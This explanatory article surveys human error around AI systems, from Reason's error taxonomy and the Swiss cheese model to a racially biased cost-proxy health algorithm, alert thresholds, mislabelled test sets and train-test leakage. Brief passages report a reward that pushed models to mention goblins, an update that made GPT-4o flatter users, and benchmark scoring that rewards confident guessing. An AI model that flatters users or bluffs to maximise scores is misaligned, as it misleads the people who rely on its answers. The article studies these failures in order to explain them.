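# Human error in, about and with artificial intelligence systems

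## What counts as a human error

Human error in artificial intelligence (AI) covers the mistakes that people make when they build AI systems, form beliefs about them and work alongside them. People choose a system's purpose, collect its training data, test it and set it up. Other people, often in a hurry and with little idea of how the system works, read its output and decide what to do. Psychologists and engineers studied most of the underlying failures in cockpits, power stations and hospitals long before AI was used there, and their terms apply to AI with some adjustment.

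A model is the program at the centre of a modern AI system, and its behaviour comes mostly from patterns in examples, called training data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. An output is whatever the model produces, such as a score, a label, a paragraph or a recommended dose. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as changing files or running commands, as well as giving answers. An AI error, which is easier to define than a human error, is an output or action that is wrong by the standard of the system's task, whatever caused it.

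### Error, bad luck and sabotage

No definition of human error is generally accepted. James Reason, the British psychologist whose terms most of the field uses, started from a minimal one in his chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (2008), which is that an error is some kind of deviation. A stumble deviates from being upright, a slip of the hand from what the person meant to do, and a bad plan from a workable route to the goal. Each is judged against a different standard, and behaviour can't be called an error without one. *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* (Bolton, 2017) makes the standard fully explicit. Engineers first model a task as a hierarchy of goals, activities and single actions, with conditions for starting, repeating and finishing each. An error is then any point where a person's behaviour departs from that model.

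Written instructions are a good standard for judging error where they exist, but much work with AI has none. A hospital, for example, may have no rule on how long a radiologist should look at a scan that the software has marked as clear. A usable definition therefore has to allow for more than one source of standards. A human error is an act, omission or judgment by a person that falls short of a standard which that person or others hold for the task. The definition includes other people's standards because a student may be content with an essay containing a reference that a chatbot invented, while the examiner is not.

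Falling short of a standard is different from getting a bad result. Reason's best-known definition, which the National Academies adopted in their report on medical mistakes, *To Err Is Human* (1999), excludes failures caused by chance. Suppose a model accurately estimates that certain patients have a 2 per cent risk of relapse, and the hospital accepts that risk. A doctor who sends home a hundred such patients should expect about two to return. Those readmissions don't show an error by the doctor or in the estimate. Errors are easier to miss when the result is good. A nurse who ignores a valid alarm has still erred, even if the patient happens to recover. Reason observed that managers, journalists and lawyers tend to assume that a monumental blunder caused a fatal outcome, when the act may have been as ordinary as switching on the kettle instead of the toaster.

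Sabotage falls outside the definition for another reason. Someone who feeds false records into a model to wreck it has not erred, because the act did what the person wanted. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, draws a similar line. Its guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) has a category of "abnormal use" for intentional acts that reflect violative or reckless use or sabotage, beyond what a designer could reasonably prevent. The international standard IEC 62366 defines the category more broadly, according to Medtec China's trade article *Why Human Factors Terminology Needs Updating*.

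Deliberate harm was rare among early AI failures. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) examined the 92 incidents then in a public database and found some malicious intent in eight. In two of the eight, the apparent malice came from software (a video-game opponent that exploited a bug, and bots that undid one another's edits on Wikipedia). A hostile person was behind each of the other six. The sample is small and includes only incidents that people chose to report. It also predates today's agents, so the proportion may well have changed.

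### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

James Reason classified errors by where the result departs from the intention. An involuntary movement does not count as an error. If the person meant to act but the action did not go as planned, the error is a slip (a correct plan carried out wrongly) or a lapse (a forgotten step). If the action went as planned but did not achieve its goal, the plan was wrong and the error is a mistake. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, usually without any wish to do harm.

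His examples come from medicine. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 makes a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. Work with AI has close equivalents, as these invented examples show. An engineer who means to set an alert at a risk score of 0.50 but types 0.05 makes a slip. A technician who turns off a safety filter to run a test and forgets to turn it back on has had a lapse. A bank analyst who uses a model built for home loans to score small businesses, exactly as planned, makes a mistake. A claims handler who approves forty recommendations unread to clear the queue, when the employer requires a full reading of each file, commits a violation.

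Mistakes come in two forms. The bank analyst applied a normally sound rule in the wrong place, which Reason called a rule-based mistake. A head teacher who has never bought essay-marking software and tests a system on the seller's sample essays has no rule to misapply. Reason called errors in such unfamiliar situations knowledge-based mistakes.

The categories matter because they call for different remedies. Training helps the head teacher but does almost nothing for the engineer, who already knew the right number. According to Reason, slips are a by-product of skill and happen during familiar work that people do largely without attention. About 40 per cent of absent-minded slips are what he called strong habit intrusions, in which a well-practised routine takes over from the intended one. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker under a low railway bridge on a route he normally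 drove in a single-decker, and six people died. A person who approves AI outputs all day could make the same kind of slip, because after several hundred correct outputs, clicking "approve" has become the well-practised routine.

These categories depend on what a person intended, but a system's log records only what the person did. A threshold of 0.05 in a settings file could be a typing slip, a mistaken belief about the right level or a knowing breach of the hospital's rules. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety specialist, instead classified errors by their visible form, such as an action that was omitted, repeated, premature or out of order. Bolton treats the two classifications as complementary, with Hollnagel's describing how an error appears and the other describing why it happened. Anyone who counts errors from logs is counting visible forms, and has to ask people or guess to find out why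 the errors happened.

### Active errors and latent conditions

Reason's most influential idea is the distinction between active and latent failures, which he drew in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990) after studying disasters of the 1980s, including the Bhopal gas leak, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Chernobyl explosion. Active failures are errors and violations by front-line staff, such as pilots and control-room crews, and do their damage at once. Latent failures are made by people distant from the accident in time and place, such as designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff, and may lie dormant for years until a local event exposes them.

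Ten years later, Reason (2000), in *Human error*, preferred the term "latent conditions", noting that the decisions that create such weaknesses may be mistaken but need not be. A hospital can choose an AI system carefully, test it properly and still acquire a weakness when its patient population changes. Latent conditions can therefore result from reasonable choices as well as from human error. Some leave lasting gaps in the defences, such as alarms that nobody trusts. Others, such as understaffing, provoke errors by the people at work, and in bad cases leave them almost no way to act correctly (a forced error).

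Reason pictured the defences as slices of Swiss cheese standing one behind another. Each slice is a safeguard, such as an automatic shutdown, a trained operator or a written procedure, and has holes that open, close and move about. A hazard reaches its victim only when holes in many slices line up for a moment. If three safeguards each miss one hazard in ten, and miss independently, then one hazard in a thousand gets through all three. But if the developer's test, the hospital's test and the nurse's check all rely on the same faulty description of what the score means, they tend to fail together, and the rate climbs back towards one in ten. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a 2005 study of the metaphor, describes the holes as opening and closing at random, but latent conditions are dangerous largely because the holes they make are correlated.

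To estimate how often problems start away from the front line, Reason's 1990 paper used figures from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that had traced 387 root causes in 180 reports of significant events. The institute attributed 52 per cent of the causes to human performance, 33 per cent to design and 7 per cent to manufacturing, and the rest were external or unknown. Adding the first three figures, Reason concluded that people had made at least 92 per cent of the causes, yet that operators had initiated only about 8 per cent of the total. He did not show how he reached the 8 per cent, but counting only failures to follow procedures, which made up 16 per cent of the human performance problems, gives that figure (0.52 × 0.16 ≈ 0.08). Also counting lack of knowledge or training against the operators, another 18 per cent of those problems, would more than double their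 share, to about 18 per cent of all causes. Even then, most causes would lie elsewhere, as Reason argued.

### The dispute over "human error" as a cause

That sensitivity to how errors are counted is one reason specialists disagree about whether human error is a cause at all. Practitioners of human reliability analysis, a method widely used in nuclear power, treat it as something to predict. An analyst splits a task into steps, gives each step a baseline probability of error and adjusts it for conditions such as haste or poor displays. If the baseline is 1 in 1,000 and haste makes the error five times as likely, the step goes wrong once in 200 attempts. The plant's risk calculations can then include that number alongside the failure rates of pumps and valves. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) work in this tradition in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*.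 They repeat the common estimate that human failure causes between 50 and 90 per cent of accidents, depending on the industry, and concede that good data are scarce and analysts still rely on expert judgment.

Even a rough advance estimate of the probability of human error lets a designer fix the worst step before anyone gets hurt.

Hollnagel and the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods object to the concept of human error as well as to the numbers. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review of sixty years of work on human error, sets out the objections. People observe an act, learn the outcome, and infer that an error linked the two, without specifying a mechanism; Dekker and Hollnagel called this a folk model of the mind. Investigators also tend to stop once they have labelled an act an error, when they should start by asking why it made sense to the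 person at the time. A 1994 report on Woods's side of the argument, from CSERIAC, a US military information centre on ergonomics, argued that organisations and designers at the "blunt end" shape what practitioners at the "sharp end" notice and do. Counting errors also encourages people to see workers as unreliable components in need of replacement. The US road safety agency assigned 94 per cent of crashes to the driver, newspapers turned this into a statement that human error causes 94 per cent of serious accidents, and Read and colleagues note that people then use such figures to justify automation.

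A case from their review is relevant to both positions. In 1942 Alphonse Chapanis, the US Army Air Force's first psychologist, investigated the B-17 bomber's unusually high number of crash landings. The switches for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and sat side by side, and pilots busy with a landing were raising the wheels when they meant to adjust the flaps. He fixed a small rubber wheel to one lever and a wedge shape to the other, and these errors almost disappeared. The case supports the critics, because "pilot error" described each crash accurately but didn't explain why the crashes kept happening. But the number of crashes is what drew attention to the B-17, so counting them helped locate the problem, even though explaining it required examining the cockpit.

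Hollnagel has contributed to both sides. He first questioned whether human error exists as a phenomenon in 1983, and in 1998 he published CREAM, the most cited of the error-analysis methods that Read and colleagues reviewed.

Read and colleagues describe three camps among researchers. Some keep the term because they think people must talk about error to learn from it, some use it only as convenient shorthand with outsiders, and some have dropped it as unclear and harmful. Read and colleagues expect the last group to grow, though they do not measure the size of any of the three. They would reject human error as a cause of accidents and replace the word with neutral ones such as "decision" or "action". They would still let designers use error-prediction methods to improve a product, though more for the insight than for the probabilities. They add that some accidents involve no error by anybody,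 because the normal work of many people can combine to push a system past a safe limit. The choice of outlook has practical effects because, as *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025) points out, the assumptions in an accident model shape what an investigation finds.

The critics argue persuasively that "human error" does not explain why something went wrong. They are less persuasive when they object to using it as a description, because a hospital that wants to learn from a missed alert has to be able to say that somebody missed it. It is sensible to use the term to describe what happened, always naming the standard by which it was an error, but never to explain why it happened.

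### Why engineers write "use error"

Safety engineers write "use error" where most people would write "user error". The newer term means that something went wrong during use, without assuming that the person was at fault. In *Technical Evaluation, Testing, and Validation of the Usability of Electronic Health Records*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Lowry, Quinn and colleagues (2012) applied the term to interface designs that lead people into wrong actions or omissions.

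The FDA guidance defines a use error more fully, as an action or failure to act that differs from what the manufacturer expected and leads to a result that the user did not expect, that was not caused solely by a device failure, and that did or could cause harm. The FDA's position on measurement is close to that of the critics of error-counting. It considers the probability of use errors very difficult to determine, since many are discovered only by watching people use the device, and it advises manufacturers to focus on the severity of the possible harm.

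Defining human error has not settled who is to blame for it. Koppel, who studies health information technology, reports that suppliers often trace errors to the teams that install their products and the clinicians who use them, and that what counts as an error depends heavily on who is judging. The manufacturer of an infusion pump knows roughly what people will do with it, but the maker of a chatbot that accepts any request in ordinary language has much vaguer expectations, which make a weak standard for judging errors.

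### Errors in AI, about AI and with AI

Asking who erred, when, and against what standard separates three kinds of human error around AI.

| Kind | Who erred | When | Against what standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error in AI | Someone who chose, built, tested or configured the system | Before anyone used an output | What a competent team would have done with the knowledge of the time |
| Error about AI | Anyone with a false belief about what an output means or what the system can do | When the belief forms, often on reading an output | The facts about the system |
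| Error with AI | People who monitor the system, approve its outputs or pass work to and from it | While the system is in use | The procedure or purpose of the shared task |

An imaginary hospital installs a system that scores every inpatient hourly for the risk of sudden collapse and pages the ward when a score passes a set level, called the decision threshold. The project team copies the threshold from the supplier's default. The hospital's rules require a trial on local patients first, but the team is short of time and skips it. The local patients differ from those in the training data, so the system misses many patients it should flag. Copying the threshold without the trial is an error in AI. In Reason's terms, it is also a violation, and it creates a latent condition.

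In June a doctor notices that no page has come for a certain patient and concludes that the patient's blood results must be normal. The system does not receive blood results. That is an error about AI, and it remains one even if the blood results turn out to be fine. (A doctor who knew the system's limits and stopped checking anyway would be showing automation bias, the habit of letting automated advice, or its silence, replace one's own checks.)

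In September a page does arrive, just before eight in the evening. The nurse who gets it understands it and means to ring the doctor, but then the shift changes. She assumes her colleague will ring, and her colleague does not know there is a call to make. The score was right and the nurse read it correctly, but the handover failed, which makes this an error with AI. A better threshold would not have prevented it, nor would a better handover have helped the patients whose scores never reached the threshold.

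Some cases fall into more than one category. A hospital may buy the system for its children's ward because a manager wrongly believes that it works on children. The belief is an error about AI and the purchase is an error in AI. It is best to record both, since correcting the manager's belief does not remove the system from the ward. Similarly, an engineer using a coding agent to update the alert software may approve the agent's changes without reading them. The approval is an error with one AI system that introduces an error in another.

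The standard for errors in AI is the hardest to set. Read and colleagues point out that front-line staff work under written rules, so anyone can see when they depart from them, whereas designers and managers weigh cost against quality and speed against safety, so their choices look like judgment calls. The same imbalance could affect the table above. The nurse had a handover procedure to follow, but if the hospital had never written a rule about local trials, the project team would have broken no rule and the damage would have been the same. The standard for errors in AI therefore has to be what a competent team would have done, not merely what the rules required.

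### How the division compares with published schemes

Most other classifications start with the machine. In *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures*, Chanda and Banerjee (2022) sorted the origins of failures into six categories, according to whether an error of omission or commission affected a system's inputs, processing or outputs. An error of omission is failing to do something that should have been done, and an error of commission is doing something that should not have been done. The categories contain 28 factors, from training data with too few records of some groups to a correct output that never reaches the person who needs it. Chanda and Banerjee excluded deliberate misuse and warned that the list is probably incomplete and its categories not strictly separate. Nearly all of their scheme is a more detailed classification of errors in AI, so it is more useful than the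 three kinds to an engineer deciding what to repair, but much less useful for understanding what users believe or how they share work with a system. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a scheme that classifies failures by whether they were accidental, negligent or malicious, and by the stage of development at which they arose.

One of Chanda and Banerjee's cases shows the difference between an error in AI and an error about AI. In Las Vegas, a driverless shuttle bus stopped for a lorry reversing across its path and stayed there, without sounding its horn, until the lorry's wheel clipped it. They classify the collision as an omission in the inputs because the developers had not provided for such a situation, which makes it an error in AI. The lorry driver made an error about AI. He had seen the shuttle and told investigators, "I figured the thing was in control". The police fined him on the spot.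 The attendant on board could not move the shuttle or sound its horn because the operating company's policy was to keep the manual controller locked in a storage compartment during rides.

That policy is hard to classify. The company adopted it before the ride, as one configures a system, but it disabled the attendant's share of the work. The policy is an error in AI if the controller counts as part of the system, and an error with AI if the system is only the software and its sensors. The three kinds of error are a working classification, not an established standard. Cases like this one are usually hard to classify because people disagree about where the AI system ends and the organisation around it begins.

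## Choosing the wrong goal or trade-off for an AI system

A system can do exactly what its designers asked and still do harm because they asked for the wrong thing. In Reason's terms this is a mistake, because the plan itself was wrong. Tests often miss this error because testers usually score a system against the goal its designers chose. Designers can go wrong in choosing what a system predicts or rewards, in deciding how probable a problem must be before the system raises an alert, and in giving the task to AI at all.

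### Cost as a proxy for medical need

Designers often want to predict something that nobody records, such as how much care a patient will need next year. They instead train the model to predict a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one they want. The best-documented case of a bad proxy comes from the United States. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that chose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that gives people with complicated illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. By industry estimates, companies and hospitals applied tools of this type to about 200 million Americans a year.

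The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and spending but not race, to predict the cost of their care in the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015 with how ill the patients turned out to be. Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

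The algorithm predicted cost well. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients. The paper suggests several reasons, including difficulties with transport, work and child care that make it harder for poorer people to see a doctor, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Because of that gap, even a more accurate forecast of spending would still underestimate how ill Black patients are.

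To measure the proxy's effect, the researchers trained three new models on the same data, changing only what each one predicted. The table shows what share of the whole group's costs and illnesses each model's top 3 per cent of patients accounted for, and how many of those patients were Black.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
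| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, but found fewer of the high-cost patients. The paper's larger figure, a rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. That figure shows the size of the gap, and no retrained model came close to it.

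### What has changed since 2019

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company replaced the cost target with an index combining health and cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. This result comes from stored records, so it doesn't show what happened to patients in hospitals.

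Within days, New York officials told UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum division sold the product, to prove that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it, as Government Technology reported in *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*. In 2020 Congress asked a federal health agency to review algorithms that use race and ethnicity, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. Reviewers of medical models can also check proxies using *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, which includes whether the prediction target properly represents patients' outcomes or needs.

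Later research has looked for ways to limit the damage when the right target is unavailable. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team had released. They trained two models to predict cost, one using 150 pieces of information about each patient, including past spending and demographics, and the other using only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and selected more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme. Past spending helps predict future spending, but high expected spending is a poor reason to assign someone a nurse. The usual advice to give a model all the available data can therefore backfire when the target is a proxy.

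Finding a bad proxy may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that its method, AEquity, identified the least biased of three targets using 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available data. Sometimes spending is the quantity of interest, as in the formula that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, uses to set payments to health plans. Designers can then correct the formula and keep spending as the target. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (Reitsma, McGuire and Rose, 2025) tested adjusted formulas on 4.4 million people and met fair spending targets for racial and ethnic minorities without worsening the overall fit.

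### A reward that favoured goblins

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, face a similar choice during reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, they score a model's answers automatically and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score, called a reward, is a proxy for what the developers want.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a badly chosen reward. OpenAI had designed the reward to encourage the playful style of "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could select. Staff later compared answers to the same problems with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they checked, the reward tended to score answers containing those words higher. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality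 produced only 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin".

The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy setting: OpenAI applied the reward only when the setting was on, yet during training mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. The company thinks this happened partly because it reused some of the model's own answers as examples in later training. It withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so staff had to add a written instruction to OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to reduce mentions of goblins.

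The finding about the reward is direct, but the spread is inferred from two rates rising together rather than from an experiment. OpenAI wanted playfulness and didn't know that its measure of playfulness favoured words like "goblin". The goblins were harmless, but a poor choice of reward also contributed to a more harmful problem in 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

### Where to set the threshold

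Even a model that predicts the right thing needs a rule for acting on its predictions. Suppose that software on a hospital ward estimates the probability p that a patient is about to deteriorate. An alert about a patient who is fine is a false positive and has a cost, C_FP, such as a nurse's wasted time. Silence about a patient who does deteriorate is a false negative, with cost C_FN. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost of alerting is (1 − p) × C_FP, because an alert is wrong only when the patient is fine. The expected cost of silence is p × C_FN. Alerting is the cheaper choice when

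(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN.

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the software should raise an alert whenever

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed emergency counts as 9 units of harm and a false alarm as 1, the alert threshold should be 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. If the installer leaves it at a default of 0.5, a patient with a 0.3 probability of an emergency gets no alert. The expected harm of not alerting is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, compared with 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for alerting. Over a hundred such patients, the default avoids seventy false alarms but misses thirty emergencies.

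A threshold of 0.5 is right only if missing an emergency is no worse than checking on a patient unnecessarily. An installer can easily make the mistake of choosing it because it looks neutral, and it seems natural to alert staff about patients who are more likely than not to deteriorate.

An alert is worth less if staff can do little about it. If prompt treatment prevents only half the harm, the avoidable cost of a miss is 4.5 and the threshold rises to 1 / 5.5, about 0.18. The formula also needs accurate probabilities. If only five in every hundred patients with a score of 0.3 deteriorate, an alert for a patient with that score costs 0.95 on average and no alert costs 0.45, so no alert is better. The cost of a false alarm may not stay fixed either, since nurses who hear too many of them stop responding. Where places are limited, as in the care management programme, the number of places sets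 the cutoff. Who gets a place then depends on how the model ranks people, which depends on the proxy.

The same arithmetic helps explain why language models confidently state falsehoods. Developers compare models on benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". A wrong answer therefore scores the same as "I don't know". C_FP is zero, so the threshold is also zero, and a model gets its best score by answering every question, even when the answer is likely to be wrong. Developers who train and select models for high scores therefore favour models that guess.

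Kalai and colleagues propose that test-setters choose a confidence level t, state it in the question and deduct t / (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points and a missed chance to answer correctly loses 1. This reverses the ward example, and the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9.

Their proof that right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing is simple and hard to dispute. It does not show how many false statements this marking causes, and the paper argues that even a model trained on flawless text would make some errors. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes right-or-wrong scoring as still the prevailing method in November 2026. It also notes that a model trained to say "I don't know" instead of guessing may do so even when it could answer correctly.

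### Whether to use AI at all

Some tasks don't suit prediction, however good the proxy and the threshold. Hospitals wanted to give places in the care management programme to the patients it would help most, and assumed these were the patients with the greatest needs. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that this assumption turns a question about cause and effect into one about prediction. Suppose that extra nursing would cut one patient's risk of an emergency admission from 90 to 85 per cent, and another's from 40 to 10 per cent. A perfect model of risk would rank the first patient higher, even though the nursing would reduce the second patient's risk by six times as much. To find the patients who would benefit most, the hospital needs evidence about the effect of the nursing, for example from a trial.

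In other tasks, the records do not contain the outcome that matters. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions wanted an algorithm to flag welfare fraud, but fraud depends on intent, which is hard to establish. According to Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, the department used inaccurate claims as its proxy, which grouped honest mistakes with fraud. Coston proposes a statistical test that developers could run before launch. They name an outcome the model must not be predicting, such as race, and check whether the model predicts every acceptable outcome better than that one. In an example using university admissions, the model passed for gender but not for race. A sound model may not pass, but Coston thinks the result should make developers ask whether the task is suitable for prediction. The test also depends on someone naming the right outcome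 to rule out, which in the hospital case would have been cost, the outcome the developers were trying to predict.

Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, give predictive policing as an example of a task where greater accuracy would leave many of the ethical problems unsolved. They see a warning sign when characteristics such as ethnic origin influence nearly all the data, or when earlier attempts to remove a bias failed because people changed their behaviour in response. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, advises developers whose AI could cause harm to ask whether AI is the best solution.

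Rejecting AI can also be a mistake, depending on what would replace it. The industry analyst Cynthia Burghard told Fierce Healthcare (*New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*) that hospitals would be "throwing the baby out with the bathwater" if they gave up such tools. The original study partly supports her. Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, and 19.2 per cent of the patients enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and enrolling the patients with the most predicted illnesses would have given 29.2 per cent. A better prediction target would therefore have raised the share of Black patients far more than the doctors' discretion did. However, the doctors had seen the flawed scores, so these figures don't show how they would have chosen without them.

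### Design error or disagreement about values

UnitedHealth responded to the study by saying that its model had predicted cost very well, "which is what it was designed to do". Other designers might choose cost as the target even though they know it will pass over sick people who spend little, because they think the programme exists to save money. Critics might think it exists to help the sickest. This raises the question of whether the designers have made an error.

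Choosing the wrong goal or trade-off for an AI system is arguably a human error, because human error includes falling short of other people's standards, and patients and regulators have standards for such choices. New York's officials told UnitedHealth that the results were unacceptable "whether intentional or not".

The case for saying no is that these designers believe nothing false and have built what they meant to build. *Introducing the Team Card* traces the bias to how designers define the problem, particularly whether they prioritize cutting costs or widening access. Thresholds also depend on priorities. If a hospital thinks a missed emergency is as bad as 9 false alarms and a patients' group thinks it is as bad as 30, their thresholds are 0.1 and about 0.03, and both are calculated correctly. Some standards can't be met together. The hospital algorithm's scores matched later spending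 about equally well for both races, but because equally ill Black patients cost less, the scores could not also match illness equally well. If it were an error to fail any standard that somebody holds, designers could not avoid error.

The second answer is better when the designers know what they are choosing. The standard for errors in AI is what a competent team would have done, and competent teams can want different things. The designers' choice may still be unjust, and it is a violation if it breaks a rule that binds them. But better engineering won't settle the dispute, because the two sides want different systems.

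The real case looks more like an error. According to the study, the algorithm was meant to predict complex health needs, and cost was a flawed measure of them. The measure was common, and Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable. The Society of Actuaries had also evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Yet researchers had known for at least two decades that less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so a competent team could have checked for this. UnitedHealth publicly defended the cost model, but the manufacturer, after confirming the gap, began working with the researchers on a different target. A company that had knowingly accepted the gap would have had less reason to change the target.

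Hospitals may share the error. Burghard asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how people used it, and noted that the study covered only one medical centre. UnitedHealth said that the score was only one of many things that should inform the choice of patients, along with the doctor's own knowledge. A hospital that bought a forecast of spending and took it for a measure of need made an error about AI as well. (Burghard also said that the product was a rules-based system and not AI at all, but a bad target would do the same damage either way.)

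After something goes wrong, a company can claim it made a deliberate choice and its critics can blame incompetence, whichever is true. MITRE recommends that developers write down the trade-offs they considered and the uses they intended. If the company had recorded before launch that the score would pass over sick patients with low spending, and that it accepted this, the record would show that the dispute was about values. It would also have given doctors and patients a chance to object before anyone missed out on care. This is one reason to settle trade-offs at the design stage instead of relying on staff to override the system.

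## Mistakes in data, testing and configuration

A team that chooses a sensible goal for an AI system can still make mistakes when labeling examples, dividing them between training and testing, writing code, judging the results, releasing the system or choosing its settings. These errors rarely make a program crash. The software keeps producing plausible outputs, so the team may learn of the problem only when an outsider checks the work or users complain.

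### Wrong labels in test data

Developers usually test a model on examples that people have labelled, and count the model wrong whenever it disagrees with a label. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) investigated how often the labels themselves are wrong in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. Because checking every example by hand would have cost too much, the researchers used a model to flag examples for which another label looked much more probable than the given one, and showed each of these examples to five paid workers. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. For the two largest sets, they checked only a random sample of the flagged examples.

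The workers confirmed about half of the suspected errors. On average, at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15 per cent in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10 per cent in QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million doodles. ImageNet, a set of photographs, had 2,916 errors in 50,000 labels, so a model that identified every photograph correctly would have scored about 94 per cent. These figures are minimums, because the workers checked only the labels that an algorithm had flagged.

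Labelling errors include slips, such as hitting the wrong key, and mistakes, such as being unable to tell two breeds of dog apart. But in 597 of the ImageNet errors, most of the workers saw both the labelled object and another one in the photograph. These errors came from the decision to allow only one label per picture.

Correcting the labels did not change how the models ranked on ImageNet, which suggests that a modest number of errors does little harm to comparisons. Comparisons become less reliable as the labels get worse. Large models had learned the labellers' habitual errors more thoroughly than small ones, and so did worse on the mislabelled pictures once people had corrected the labels. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if the prevalence of mislabelled pictures rose by just 6 per cent, the small model ResNet-18 would be more accurate than the larger ResNet-50. A company whose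 own data is messier than ImageNet could therefore be misled by test scores into choosing the wrong model.

Chatbot developers depend on another kind of label, made by a person who reads two answers and marks the better one. Labels that mark the worse answer instead are widespread, according to *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025). *RLTHF* (2025) swapped the labels that looked reversed, which were 25 per cent of those in a set of chatbot conversations and 20 per cent in a set of summaries. On the conversations, a model trained with the swapped labels beat the starting model in 55.7 per cent of comparisons, against 51.0 per cent with the original labels. On the summaries, the figure rose only from 59.4 to 60.2 per cent. Many of the original conversation labels were therefore probably wrong, but not necessarily all of those that were swapped.

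### The same patient in training and test data

Developers keep some labelled examples out of training to test the model on new cases. If information about those examples gets into training anyway, which researchers call leakage, the test overstates the model's ability.

A hospital might have 400 chest scans, two from each of 200 patients, half of whom have a lung disease. If an engineer shuffles the scans, trains a model on 320 of them and tests it on the other 80, each test scan has a 320 in 399 chance that the same patient's other scan was used in training. About 64 of the 80 test scans will therefore show patients who are also in the training data. A model that has learned nothing about the disease but can recognise individual patients, perhaps from an old fracture, could repeat the diagnosis that went with them in training. It would get those 64 scans right and, by guessing, about half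 of the other 16. Its test score would be about 72 out of 80, or 90 per cent, but it would be right only about half the time on new patients.

The engineer should have shuffled the patients instead of the scans, so that both scans of each person landed on the same side of the split. In James Reason's terms, this is a rule-based mistake, because the engineer applied a method that is sound for unrelated examples to paired ones, where it gives misleading results. Few people investigate the mistake because its only visible sign is an excellent score.

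Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gathered 20 papers that together found leakage in 329 scientific studies using machine learning, across 17 fields. Among the papers that reported how many studies they examined, the affected share ranged from 11 of 58 in software engineering to all 62 in one radiology review. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguished eight types of leakage, some of which are textbook errors and others open research problems.

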